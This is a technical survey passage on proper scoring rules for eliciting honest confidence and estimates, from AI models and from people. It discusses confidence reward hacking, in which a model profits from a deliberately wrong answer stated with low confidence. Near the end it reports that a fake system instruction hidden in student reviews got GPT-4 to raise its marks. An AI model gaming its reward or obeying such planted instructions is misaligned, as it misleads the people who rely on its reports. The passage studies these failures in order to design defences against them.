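The left-hand side is how much more the rule penalizes a right answer than a wrong one at the same stated confidence. For the Brier score it is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so λ = 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic rule it is ln((1 − p)/p), which has no upper limit, so no finite λ is enough. (The last line of the printed proof leaves out λ, but the condition itself is correct.)

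### A test for any reward

Tan and colleagues put the condition in a form that is easier to check. Let R(q) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence q, and W(q) the reward for a wrong one. Assuming that both functions have continuous slopes R′ and W′, a reward scheme is safe from confidence reward hacking exactly when all of the following hold:

1. R′(q)/(q − 1) and W′(q)/q are the same function, h(q).
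2. h(q) is never positive.
3. As q approaches 0, R(q) is at least as high as W(q).

If h(q) is always negative, the honest report is the only best one, and a likelier answer always has a strictly higher expected reward.

The conditions on h make honest reporting the AI's best choice. If its answer is right with probability p, the slope of its expected reward with respect to q is (q − p)h(q). Because h is negative, the expected reward rises until q = p and then falls. The third condition gives the AI a reason to put effort into finding an answer that is more likely to be right. The slope of the honest value is R(p) − W(p), so a likelier answer is worth more as long as right answers earn more than wrong ones at the same confidence. The gap between R and W is smallest at zero confidence, so the designer only needs to compare them there.

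When the AI has almost no confidence in its answer, a right answer must not earn less than a wrong one. Under RLCR both earn 0, so it only just meets this condition. Under the Brier score alone, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0. A reward for being right with k = 2 gives the same values. Under the logarithmic rule, the right answer earns minus infinity.

The theorem in Tan and colleagues lets the reward for being right vary with the stated confidence, and they present it as a generalization for that reason. The algebra is less different than this suggests, because a designer can always move such variation into the penalty S, where the condition in Damani and colleagues also applies to it. The more useful additions are the check at a single point and a method for building safe rewards.

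The method starts from a quiz that Tan and colleagues take from Adam Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the AI should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure. The method extends this to a series of quizzes with different values of t. The AI gives one answer and one confidence q, which enters the answer in every quiz where t is below q. Its expected score is highest when it enters exactly those quizzes where t is below its real probability of being right, so it reports that probability. A deliberate mistake gains it nothing, because a wrong answer loses points in every quiz it is entered in, and the AI can get 0 by entering none.

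The designer can give the quizzes any positive weights, as long as the total stays finite for every q below 1. With a weight of 2(1 − t), the total is f, so RLCR is one member of this family. With equal weights, a right answer earns q and a wrong one earns q + ln(1 − q). This reward is safe even though it has no lower limit for confident mistakes. An unlimited penalty on wrong answers is therefore harmless, and the logarithmic rule fails because it also puts one on right answers.

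Safe rewards can still differ in how they penalize small errors in the stated confidence. If the AI has a 0.5 chance of being right, under f it loses 0.04 by reporting either 0.3 or 0.7. With equal weights, it loses about 0.03 by reporting 0.3 and about 0.06 by reporting 0.7, so an AI that can't judge its chances exactly would do better to report too low a confidence than too high.

Setting a minimum confidence can repair the logarithmic rule. With k = 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, a right and a wrong answer earn the same at a confidence of 1/203. Tan and colleagues suggest restricting confidence to the range from 1/203 to 202/203, and they trace the idea to a "truncated logarithmic scoring system" that Shuford, Albert and Massengill described in 1966. At the full weight of k = 1, the minimum would have to be about 0.27, so the AI could not express serious doubt.

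### Which questions can accompany a decision

Economists have the same problem in experiments. They often ask a participant to make a choice and then report their confidence in it, and may pay for both. In *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2025) describe a participant who doesn't know the right answer to a multiple-choice question but is sure that one of the options is wrong. This participant may earn more by choosing that option and reporting that it is almost certainly wrong. Pęski and Stewart ask which questions a researcher can add to a decision so that only a truthful report is optimal and the best choice stays the same.

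They find that a question is always suitable if it is *aligned* with the payoff. A question is aligned if, for each possible choice, the researcher can use a fixed rescaling and a fixed shift to turn the quantity in the question into the payoff plus some amount that doesn't depend on the choice. "What payoff do you expect?" and "How much do you expect to lose compared with the best choice in hindsight?" are aligned in every decision problem. "How likely is it that your choice was the best one?" generally isn't, and in many problems no payment can make it work.

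This is consistent with the theorem about RLCR, where a model reports the probability that its own answer is right, because the payoffs differ. Under RLCR, a right answer has a payoff of 1 and every other answer has a payoff of 0. The probability of being right therefore equals the expected payoff, so the question that elicits it is aligned.

An earlier draft of the paper, *Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation* (2025), gives an example in which a participant guesses which of at least four possibilities is true. If only the right guess pays, the researcher can ask how likely the guess is to be right. If a neighboring guess pays half as much, that question is no longer aligned, and Pęski and Stewart prove that every payment scheme fails for some beliefs.

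Suppose the firm asks on which day a ship will dock, and it pays the AI 1 for the right day and 0.5 for the day before or after. The AI gives Monday a probability of 0.45, Tuesday 0.10 and Wednesday 0.45. Its best answer is Tuesday, with an expected payoff of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for Monday or Wednesday. Now suppose the firm also asks how likely the named day is to be exactly right, scores that probability under f, and adds the score to the payoff. This adds an expected 0.01 for Tuesday but about 0.20 for Monday, so the AI switches to Monday. If the firm instead asks for the expected payoff and scores that under f, the AI keeps Tuesday and reports 0.55.

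The payment that Pęski and Stewart construct for aligned questions is close to Armstrong's. For a report r of the expected payoff u, in the simplest case, it is

u(r − L) − r²/2,

where L is a number below every possible payoff. If L were 0, this would be exactly half of f(r, u). Since the payoff can be 0, L has to be slightly negative, which amounts to a small extra reward for the payoff itself. The same addition would help with RLCR's weak incentive on hard questions, because raising a very small chance of success would then increase the reward by more than its square.

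A researcher can avoid the restriction by asking for a probability for every possible answer, because the choice of answer then doesn't affect what the rule scores. Pęski and Stewart point out that this is burdensome for people when there are many possibilities. Damani and colleagues note that listing and scoring every possible answer is usually impractical for language models too.

On a test of several questions, an AI can state a separate confidence for each answer, and a sum of RLCR rewards keeps every answer and confidence honest as long as no answer affects the marking of another. Only some questions about the test as a whole can be asked without distorting the answers. Pęski and Stewart show that when each right answer earns a point, a researcher can ask for the expected improvement from the first half of the test to the second. A researcher can also ask for the expected total score,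 because it is the expected payoff, but not for the probability of scoring above some cutoff, at least on a test of three or more questions. A firm that sends an AI ten questions can therefore reward it for estimating how many it expects to get right, but rewarding it for estimating the probability of getting at least eight right may give it a reason to change its answers.

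## Theory: which quantities can have a score of their own

Pęski and Stewart's restrictions arise because the AI makes a decision as well as a report. Even when the AI only makes a report, some quantities are not elicitable. A quantity is *elicitable* if some scoring rule makes the honest report the unique best one. For example, the firm can elicit the average or the median of a ship's delay, but not the variance.

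### Means, medians and other quantiles

The formula f covers means and probabilities. *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2017) points out that absolute error elicits the median. Suppose the AI thinks the ship will be on time with probability 0.3, one day late with probability 0.3 and ten days late with probability 0.4. The mean delay is 4.3 days and the median is one day. If the penalty is the distance between the report and the actual delay, the AI expects to lose 3.9 by reporting 1 and 4.56 by reporting 4.3. Raising the report slightly brings it closer to every longer delay and takes it further from every other one, so the AI gains by raising it only while the actual delay is more likely than not to be longer.

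Unequal penalties give the other quantiles. If the AI loses 9 points for each day the delay exceeds its report and 1 point for each day the delay falls short, it will raise its report until there is only a one-in-ten chance that the ship will be later than that. The quantile has to be unique, or several reports will tie. Frongillo and Waggoner also list ratios of two means as elicitable, and Armstrong's conditional estimate is such a ratio.

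### Why the variance has no score of its own

Suppose a ship has an engine fault. If the fault is small, the ship will be 1 or 3 days late with equal probability. If it is serious, the delay will be 9 or 11 days, again with equal probability. The variance of the delay is 1 in both cases.

Suppose some scoring rule did elicit the variance. An AI that knew the fault was small would get its highest expected score by reporting 1, and so would an AI that knew it was serious. For any given report, the expected score of an AI that considers the two faults equally likely is the average of the other two AIs' expected scores, so its best report is also 1. But its honest answer is 17, because it doesn't know whether to expect a delay of about 2 days or about 10. The rule would therefore reward a false report, so no such rule can exist.

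The general test, which goes back to Kent Osband's 1985 doctoral thesis, is that if two beliefs give a quantity the same value, any mixture of them must give it that value too. Mathematicians say such a quantity has convex level sets. Means and medians pass the test. For example, if two beliefs each have a mean delay of 5 days, any mixture of them also has a mean of 5 days.

Some quantities pass the test but still aren't elicitable. The mode, or most likely value, is easy to elicit when there is a short list of possibilities, because the firm can pay 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. For a continuous quantity such as the exact time of arrival, the mode still passes the test, since mixing two beliefs with the same mode leaves it unchanged. But no scoring rule elicits it, according to a 2014 proof by Heinrich cited in the survey by Frongillo and Waggoner.

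### Getting the variance from two reports

An AI could always report its entire probability distribution, and the firm could calculate any quantity from that. Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *On Elicitation Complexity*, therefore argue that researchers should ask how many numbers a quantity requires, rather than whether it is elicitable. The variance requires two, so the firm asks for a, the AI's estimate of E(X), and b, its estimate of E(X²), where X is the delay. It rewards the AI with f(a, X) + f(b, X²) and calculates the variance as b − a². For the small fault, the honest reports are 2 and 5, which give a variance of 5 − 4 = 1. For the unknown fault, they are 6 and 53, which give 53 − 36 = 17.

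The AI can also report a mean m and a variance s directly, as long as a program converts them into a = m and b = m² + s before scoring. The second term then depends on both reports, but honest reporting is still optimal because each pair (m, s) corresponds to exactly one pair (a, b). Fissler and Ziegel (2015) use this argument, called the revelation principle, in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* to prove that the mean and variance are elicitable together.

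The rule f(m, X) + f(s, (X − m)²) may seem simpler, but it can reward the AI for reporting a false mean, because it compares s with the squared distance between the delay and the AI's own reported mean. For the small fault, honest reports of m = 2 and s = 1 score 4 + 1 = 5 on average. If the AI reports m = 5, the expected squared distance rises to 10, and by also reporting s = 10 the AI scores −5 + 100 = 95 on average. Honest reports get a higher average score from f when the quantity is larger, so the AI has a reason to make the squared distance large.

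A different joint score avoids this. Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues (2014), in *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets*, build scores from the logarithm of a probability density. For the mean and variance, their method uses the normal distribution and leads, apart from constants, to the reward

−ln s − (X − m)²/s.

This works even if the AI's beliefs don't follow a normal distribution. With the small fault, an honest AI scores −1 on average. An AI that claims a mean of 5 can average at most about −3.3, because its best option is then to report a variance of 10, and this score gives lower rewards for larger variances.

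The two separate scores are simpler, but a small error in the reported mean, a, can cause a large error in the variance, which the firm computes as b − a². Suppose the firm counts days from 1 January and the ship is due on day 100. If the AI overstates the mean by 0.1 and gets b exactly right, the computed variance is about −19.4 instead of 1. If the firm counts from the due date, the same mistake gives 0.59. The AI loses only 0.01 points in either case.

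The relative weights of the scores don't matter for an AI that can report both numbers exactly, but *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (Hu and Kash, 2025) shows that they matter for a system whose model is too simple. For example, a system might always assume a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts whose variance equals its mean. For the small fault, it would arrive at a variance of 2 if trained on the mean alone and about 1.79 if trained on E(X²) alone, which is closer to the true value of 1. In Hu and Kash's simulations, the best choice was often to give one of the scores no weight.

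If the firm can observe several outcomes, it may need fewer reports. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) studies scores that compare one report with several observations. If the delays of two sister ships are independent and follow the same distribution, half the squared difference between them has an expected value equal to the variance, so the firm can elicit the variance with a single report. This no longer works if the same storm delays both ships. If their delays were always equal, the result would be 0 however much those delays varied from voyage to voyage.

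### Expected shortfall

Banks and their regulators use *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases, to decide how much capital a bank should hold. For the shipping firm, counting what arrives is easier than counting what is lost, so let X be the value of the cargo on arrival, in millions. Suppose the firm wants the average of X over the worst tenth of voyages.

The average for the worst tenth fails Osband's test. It is 5 if the cargo is always worth 5. It is also 5 if the cargo is worth 2 with probability 0.05 and 8 otherwise, because the worst tenth is then half 2s and half 8s. But an AI that considers these two situations equally likely should give a worst-tenth average of 4.25 rather than 5, because a quarter of the worst tenth is 2s and the rest is 5s.

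The firm can solve this by also asking for the quantile where the worst tenth begins. Call the reported quantile t and the reported average e, and let

z = t − 10 × max(t − X, 0).

Raising t by a small amount adds the same amount to z, but also subtracts ten times that amount if the cargo turns out to be worth less than t. So the expected value of z is highest when t is the true quantile, where it equals the average for the worst tenth of cases. The firm rewards the AI with f(e, z) and requires e to be positive. As with the choice of port, the AI does best by choosing the t with the highest expected z and reporting that expectation honestly.

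For the cargo worth 2 or 8, the honest reports are t = 8 and e = 5, with an expected reward of 25. If the AI reports t = 6 instead, the expected value of z is only 4, and its expected reward is at most 16.

This score belongs to a family that Fissler and Ziegel derive for the pair of a quantile and its expected shortfall, and their result showed that such a pair can be elicitable. The thesis *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) connects expected shortfall with the variance. The variance is the lowest expected squared error, which the AI reaches by reporting the mean, and expected shortfall is likewise the best expected score for reporting a quantile. Each becomes elicitable once the AI also reports the corresponding mean or quantile.

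Checking a joint score can be difficult. In *Supplement to "Erratum: Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle"*, Fissler and Ziegel (2019) correct their own conditions for it, giving an example of a score that met the published conditions but favoured a false report. For an outcome certain to be 0, the honest pair (0, 0) scored −2 and the false pair (2, −1.8) scored about −11.6, where lower is better. The problem arises only if the designer restricts the allowed reports in unusual ways. The original proof holds when the only restriction is that e can't exceed t.

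### When a joint score has to be a sum

If each quantity is elicitable separately, the firm can always add up their scores. For some sets of quantities, but not all, it could also use a joint score that isn't a sum.

Fissler and Ziegel prove that every valid joint score for several different quantiles is a sum of separate scores, one for each quantile. They assume that the expected score varies smoothly with the reports and that the AI could hold a wide enough range of beliefs. In particular, it must be possible to change the probability density at one quantile without changing it at the others or moving any of the quantiles.

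Means allow more freedom. Suppose the AI reports q₁ for the storm and q₂ for the ship docking by Sunday, with outcomes u₁ and u₂, and its penalty is

(q₁ − u₁)² + (q₂ − u₂)² + (q₁ − u₁)(q₂ − u₂).

The last term combines both reports, but the AI still minimizes its expected penalty only by reporting both estimates truthfully. If the reports differ from its estimates by d₁ and d₂, the expected penalty rises by d₁² + d₂² + d₁d₂, which is positive unless both differences are zero. The penalty on the sister ships failed because it compared the reports with each other instead of with the outcomes. In *Vector-Valued Property Elicitation*, Frongillo and Kash (2015) showed that means, and ratios of means with a common denominator, allow joint scores that aren't sums of separate scores. They conjectured that no other quantities do, apart from relabelled versions of these.

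The quantile and expected shortfall are a counterexample, since no valid joint score for them is a sum of separate scores for each. If such a sum worked, the firm could hold t fixed and use the other term to elicit expected shortfall alone, which is impossible. They also disprove a claim in Osband's thesis that any valid joint score for a quantile and other quantities must split into one score for the quantile and another for the rest.

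Sums have an advantage when the AI makes mistakes. In 2008, Nicolas Lambert, David Pennock and Yoav Shoham proposed that a score should be *accuracy-rewarding*, meaning that moving the reports closer to the truth always raises the expected score. A sum of f terms has this property. The storm and ship penalty and the cargo score above don't, because a mistake about one number gives the AI a reason to misreport the other. Under the storm and ship penalty, an AI that overstates q₁ by 0.2 does best by understating q₂ by 0.1. In the cargo example, an AI that is stuck on t = 6 scores 16 with e = 4 but only 15 with the correct e = 5.

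### Coherence without a coherence rule

Separately scored probabilities will still be consistent with one another if the AI maximises its expected total score under a single probability distribution, because its best reports are then the probabilities from that distribution. The firm doesn't need to tell the AI that the probabilities of "storm" and "no storm" must add up to 1.

A stronger result holds even if the AI's beliefs are incoherent. Suppose it gives a storm a probability of 0.7 and no storm 0.5. The table compares the total Brier penalty for these reports with that for the coherent reports 0.6 and 0.4.

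| Reports for storm and no storm | Penalty if the storm comes | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The coherent reports get a penalty 0.02 lower in both cases, so the AI should switch to them no matter how likely a storm is. We can see why by plotting each pair of reports as a point on a graph. The coherent pairs lie on the line where the two numbers add up to 1, as do the two possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The total Brier penalty is the squared distance from the reports to the outcome. Moving from (0.7, 0.5) to the nearest point on the line, (0.6, 0.4), reduces the squared distance to each outcome by 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02.

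Bruno de Finetti proved the general result for the Brier score, and Predd and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended it to sums of any continuous, strictly proper score. For every incoherent set of reports, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. If a set is already coherent, no other set scores at least as well in every case. Under the logarithmic rule, for instance, 0.6 and 0.4 again beat 0.7 and 0.5 whether or not the storm comes.

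Later work extends the result in other directions. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) studies infinitely many forecasts, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that incoherent reports can lose in this way even when the total score isn't a sum.

The rule has to be proper. Suppose a ship is equally likely to reach any of three ports first, and the firm penalizes absolute errors. If the AI gives the honest, coherent reports of 1/3 for each port, its total penalty is 4/3 points, whichever port the ship reaches first. If it reports 0 for all three, the penalty is only 1. This happens because reporting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and when an event is scored as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the median is 0 for any probability below 1/2. Under the Brier score, the penalty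 is 2/3 for the honest reports and 1 for the three zeros.

De Finetti's result is also a reason to expect training to pull a language model's confidences in rival answers towards a sum of one, because a model whose confidences add up to more or less than one could score higher on every question.

### Asking about dependence

The firm can't learn how events are related by scoring each one separately. For example, two fair coins might be independent or might always land the same way up. In both cases, the AI reports 0.5 for heads on each coin and expects a total of 0.5 under f. Adding a product of errors, as in the storm and ship penalty, would make the AI's expected penalty depend on how the coins are related, but its best reports would still be 0.5 and 0.5.

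The firm also has to ask about the joint event. If the AI reports the probability that both coins land heads, its honest answer is 0.25 for independent coins and 0.5 for coins that always match. This is an ordinary yes-or-no event, so the firm can add one more f term and the additivity proof still applies. For the storm and the ship, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the joint probability is 0.21 if the two are unrelated and 0 if the ship docks only when there is no storm. Coherence requires the joint probability to be no more than 0.3, the probability that the ship docks. An AI that reported 0.35 could improve its total score in every outcome by correcting its numbers.

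The same method works for quantities other than probabilities. To find the covariance of two delays, X and Z, the firm asks for E(X), E(Z) and E(XZ) and subtracts the product of the first two from the third.

Asking about every pair of events may not be enough. Suppose someone flips two fair coins independently, then places a third heads up exactly when the first two match. Any two of the three coins are independent, so for each pair the AI reports a 1/4 probability that both are heads, just as it would for three independent fair coins. But the probability of three heads is 1/4 instead of 1/8. Ten events have 45 pairs, and a full description of how the events are related takes 1,023 numbers, so in practice the firm has to pick the combinations that matter for its decisions.

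## Theory: when each estimate takes effort

A separable rule gives the AI a reason to report what it believes, but an AI that has done no work also has beliefs it can report honestly. Suppose the firm asks how likely a storm is to close the port. The AI can honestly answer 0.5 at once from past records, or it can run weather models first and give a better-informed answer. Whether the AI runs the models depends on how much effort they take to run and on how much better information raises the honest value, the score the AI expects from an honest report.

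### What an investigation is worth

Suppose the weather models will move the AI's estimate from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. Under f, an AI that honestly reports an estimate Q expects a reward of Q², so it expects 0.25 if it doesn't investigate. If it does, it expects the average of 0.81 and 0.01, which is 0.41. The AI therefore expects to gain 0.16 by investigating, and it will investigate only if that gain outweighs the effort. The Brier reward gives the same gain, since it differs from f only by a term that the AI can't affect.

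Under a strictly proper rule, information that might change the AI's estimate always has some value, but that value can be very small. If the models only move the estimate to 0.55 or 0.45, the AI gains 0.0025.

When the firm adds up the scores for several questions, the gains from investigating them add up too, so the AI can decide separately whether each question is worth the effort. According to *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, a risk-averse AI decides in a similar way, but values an uncertain reward at the guaranteed payment it would accept instead.

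### The best rule for a limited reward

The firm could make any investigation worthwhile by multiplying the reward by a large enough number. To rule this out, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, require every score to lie between 0 and 1 and look for the proper rule that gives the largest gain from investigating. Their work was motivated by courses where students are graded on their reviews of each other's homework, and no grade can exceed full marks. A quadratic rule had failed to get students to put enough effort into these reviews.

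If the AI starts at 0.5, the best rule is the zero-one rule. It gives a score of 1 if the outcome the AI called more likely happens, 0 if it doesn't, and 0.5 for a report of exactly 0.5. The honest value is the larger of Q and 1 − Q. Plotted against Q, it forms a V with its lowest point at 0.5, so Li and colleagues call the rule V-shaped. The table compares the zero-one rule with the quadratic rule 1 − (q − u)², the Brier reward raised by 1 to fit the same range.

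| Estimate after investigating | Gain under the V-shaped rule | Gain under the quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.45 or 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

The V rises steeply as soon as the AI learns anything, while the quadratic rule's honest value is almost flat near 0.5. Li and colleagues prove that if the best rule gives a gain of c, the quadratic rule may give as little as c², as it does in each row here.

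For other starting estimates, the bottom of the V moves to the AI's *prior*, its estimate before investigating. With a prior of 0.2, one optimal rule gives a larger reward for the more surprising finding, giving 1 for correctly warning of a storm and 0.625 for correctly ruling one out. A false alarm earns 0.375, a missed storm earns nothing, and reporting the prior earns 0.5.

The designer has to know the prior to use this rule, although an error of ε in the prior reduces the gain by at most 3ε. Li and colleagues show that the quadratic rule's worst-case gain is within a factor of 32 of the best that any rule can guarantee without using the prior.

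Because the V-shaped rule isn't strictly proper, the AI has an incentive to find out which way to lean but no incentive to report accurately how strongly it leans. A designer can fix this by mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule, which barely reduces the incentive to investigate.

The AI's incentive to investigate also depends on which question the firm asks. Suppose the AI can find out exactly what fraction of a cargo will arrive undamaged. The fraction is nearly always 49 or 51 percent, with a 1 percent chance that all or none of the cargo survives. If the firm asks for the expected fraction, investigating raises the AI's expected score by only about 0.015, even under the best rule. If it asks for the probability that more than half the cargo survives, investigating raises the expected score by 0.5.

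### Many questions and one decision to investigate

Suppose the firm now asks n questions but still caps the total reward at 1. Li and colleagues show that scoring each question separately and averaging the scores can greatly weaken the AI's incentive to investigate. In their model, the AI must choose between investigating everything and investigating nothing.

In their example, every question has a prior of 0.5. An investigation independently settles each question with probability 1/n; otherwise the AI learns nothing about it. Each question is worth 0.5/n to the AI under the V-shaped rule, and so is the average of all n.

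The alternative is a *max-over-separate* rule. The firm uses the AI's report to determine which question has the highest expected score, and it scores only that question. In this example, the AI gains 0.5 whenever the investigation settles at least one question.

| Number of questions | Gain from investigating, average rule | Gain from investigating, max-over-separate rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
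| 2 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.32 |

With 100 questions, the max-over-separate rule gives an incentive about 63 times as large as the average does. Li and colleagues prove that the average can fall short of the best rule by a factor proportional to the number of questions, but never by more. The best max-over-separate rule always achieves at least one eighth of the largest possible gain, even if the questions are related, and achieves the full gain when the possible estimates are spread symmetrically around the prior.

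Averaging does badly here because most of the questions stay unsettled, which dilutes the reward for the few that the AI can answer. If the investigation settled every question, both rules would give a gain of 0.5. Scoring only one randomly chosen question doesn't help, because the AI's expected score still equals the average.

### Why max-over-separate is still proper

The max-over-separate rule breaks the first condition on the checklist for separable rules, because the report on one question can determine whether another question counts. An example with two questions shows that honesty is still optimal.

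Suppose both priors are 0.5, and after investigating, the AI believes the storm has probability 0.9 and the ship has a 0.4 chance of docking by Sunday. Under the V-shaped rule, an honest report has an expected score of 0.9 on the storm and 0.6 on the ship. The firm scores the storm, so the AI expects a score of 0.9.

The AI could make the firm score the ship instead by claiming that the ship has no chance of docking. That claim would imply a score of 1, but the AI believes the ship has a 60% chance of failing to dock, so it expects 0.6. Whichever question the AI steers the firm towards, it can't expect more than that question's honest value, and an honest report already gets it the highest honest value on the list.

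This argument works only if the firm can calculate the honest value from the report. For expected values, f meets this condition because its honest value is the square of the reported number. Squared error doesn't, because its honest value depends on the variance, which the AI hasn't reported.

The rule has a serious weakness for a firm that wants several estimates. In the example, the AI could report any number between 0.1 and 0.9 for the ship without affecting its score. Li and colleagues point out that the incentives would be the same if the AI named its best question and reported one number. To get honest answers to the other questions, the firm has to add a strictly proper score for each of them. For instance, it could give the max-over-separate rule a weight of 0.9 and the average of the quadratic scores a weight of 0.1. Misreporting any number would then lower the AI's expected score,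 and the gain from investigating would be at least nine tenths of the gain under the max-over-separate rule alone.

### When the AI chooses which questions to investigate

A max-over-separate rule also gives the AI little reason to keep working once it has one good answer. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that decides separately whether to work on each question. The prior for each question is 0.5, and working on a question either reveals its answer or reveals nothing.

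Suppose a single question takes effort c to investigate, and investigating it finds the answer with probability p. The firm then needs a maximum reward of at least 2c/p. It gives the maximum reward for a correct answer, half of it for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. If c is 0.1 and p is 0.5, the smallest such rewards are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

For several questions, Hartline and colleagues use two kinds of rule. A *threshold rule* gives the full reward if the AI correctly answers at least a set number of questions and gets none wrong. An AI that knows too few answers could otherwise gain by guessing the rest, so the rule gives it the reward it would expect from guessing. If the threshold is three and the AI knows two answers, it can report only those two and receive 0.5.

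Suppose there are two questions, and the AI can find the answer to either for certain with 0.3 units of effort. The table shows its expected reward minus its total effort, using V-shaped scores for the first two rules.

| Rule | Investigates neither | Investigates one | Investigates both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | **0.50** | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Max-over-separate | 0.50 | **0.70** | 0.40 |
| Threshold of two | 0.25 | 0.20 | **0.40** |

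Only the threshold rule makes the AI investigate both questions. It does so by giving an uninformed AI a reward of 0.25 instead of 0.50, which leaves more of the limited reward for informed answers.

The other kind, a *truncated separate rule*, adds up separate scores, subtracts a constant and cuts off the total at the limits of the allowed range. An average has to keep each score small so that even a perfect record stays under the cap. The firm can use larger scores with a truncated rule, because with many questions the total usually stays close to its expected value and seldom has to be cut off. Truncation can make a proper rule improper, so the designer has to choose the constant and the sizes of the scores to prevent this.

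Finding the best rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Hartline and colleagues therefore prove guarantees for these simpler rules. With a maximum reward of 11, a truncated rule gets the firm at least as much value as the best set of investigations that take a total effort of up to 1. With a maximum reward of 1, the better of a truncated rule and a threshold rule achieves at least 1/1,091 of the best possible value. This fraction is far too small to be useful to a designer, but it doesn't shrink as the number of questions grows.

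### Estimates written in prose

An AI may also answer the firm in a paragraph, for example by writing that the port will stay open but the cargo will miss its customs deadline. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, use a language model to turn text like this into reports that a proper rule can score. They tested the method on students' reviews of each other's homework, treating the instructor's review of the same homework as the outcome. The method has four steps:

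1. The model reads all the instructor's reviews for an assignment and lists the points they raise, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct.
2. It records whether each of the instructor's reviews is positive or negative on each point. The frequencies become the priors.
3. It reads a student's review in the same way. If the student doesn't mention a point, the program treats this as a report of the prior.
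4. A proper rule scores each point, and the program averages the scores or applies max-over-separate.

Wu and Hartline assume that a student either knows the truth about a point or knows only the prior. The method therefore can't distinguish "probably correct" from "correct", which would matter to a firm that wants probabilities.

The data came from three university classes, with 628 reviews by 59 students. Wu and Hartline ranked the students in each class by their average score and compared this ranking with those based on the instructor's marks for the written reviews and on overall course grades. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The version of ElicitationGPT in the table averages V-shaped scores over the two topics with the most points.

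| Comparison | Algorithms 1 | Algorithms 2 | Mechanism design |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElicitationGPT and instructor's marks | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 asked directly for a mark, and instructor's marks | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| ElicitationGPT and course grades | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 asked directly, and course grades | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Instructor's marks and course grades | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

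ElicitationGPT predicted course grades better than the instructor's marks for reviewing did, even though those marks count towards the grades. But each class had only 12 to 24 students, and this result comes from the most consistent of four versions. Averaging over all topics gave a correlation of only 0.27 with course grades in the second algorithms class. The results also depended on the language model. With GPT-3.5, the correlations with the instructor's marks fell to 0.18 and 0.11 in the two algorithms classes.

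When Wu and Hartline scored the numerical part of the reviews from the algorithms classes, max-over-separate matched the instructor's marks less closely than averaged quadratic scores did, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.49 compared with 0.84 and 0.72. An instructor looks at the whole review, while max-over-separate scores only its most surprising claim. These comparisons don't show which rule makes students work harder, because they use reviews that the students had already written.

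*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same steps but fits the rule to the instructor's marks. It adds up a separate proper score for each point and chooses the scores that minimize the squared difference from the instructor's mark out of 10. On 516 reviews from the two algorithms classes, the average squared difference was 1.73, compared with 3.74 for giving every review the same mark. The ordinary correlation with the instructor's marks was 0.72. ElicitationGPT, using the same newer language model, reached 0.29 with averaging and 0.21 with max-over-separate.

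The comparison favors the fitted rule because Lu and colleagues don't describe testing it on reviews left out of the fitting. Each assignment had about 23 reviews and 10 to 12 points, and each point adds six adjustable numbers to the rule. The scores must be proper, which limits these numbers, but a rule with so many of them could still fit much of the noise in the marks.

The fitted scores also determine where students benefit from effort. They depended strongly on what students said about whether an algorithm's logic was correct, but hardly at all on what they said about clarity, so a student marked by this rule would gain little from checking whether a solution was clearly written.

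### When the language model misreads the text

If the model reads every text correctly, a student who either knows a point or knows only the prior does best by writing what they believe. This holds even if the list of points is poor, because the rule still scores each listed point properly. However, a poor list may leave out what the instructor cares about.

Misreading the student's review is more serious. Lu and colleagues cite a theorem by Wu and Hartline that honesty remains optimal as long as the model misreads a student's view of a point less than half the time. This holds for the V-shaped rule with a prior of 0.5. If a student knows that a proof is correct and the model reverses the student's statement 40 percent of the time, the student expects a score of 0.6 for saying so and 0.5 for saying nothing. But under the quadratic rule, saying nothing earns 0.75, so the student should say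 the proof is correct only if the model reverses the statement less than a quarter of the time. The fitted rules can also require an error rate well below one half for honesty to be optimal.

The method also guarantees that a student who hasn't looked at the homework can't expect a higher score than they would get for writing "I don't know". The model may misread what the student writes, but it still turns it into some fixed set of reports, and under a proper rule no fixed set beats the prior on average. This is true even if the model misreads the instructor's reviews, because the priors come from those same readings. Asking a model directly for a mark doesn't give this guarantee. When Wu and Hartline added a fake system instruction to the reviews, asking for a slightly higher mark, GPT-4 raised its marks by an average of 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its prompt warned it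 about such tricks.

The honesty theorem, by contrast, assumes that the model reads the instructor's reviews correctly. If it consistently misreads them, the rule scores students against the wrong outcome, and a student who notices the pattern does best by predicting the model's misreading.

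## Theory and simulation: when a report can change the outcomes

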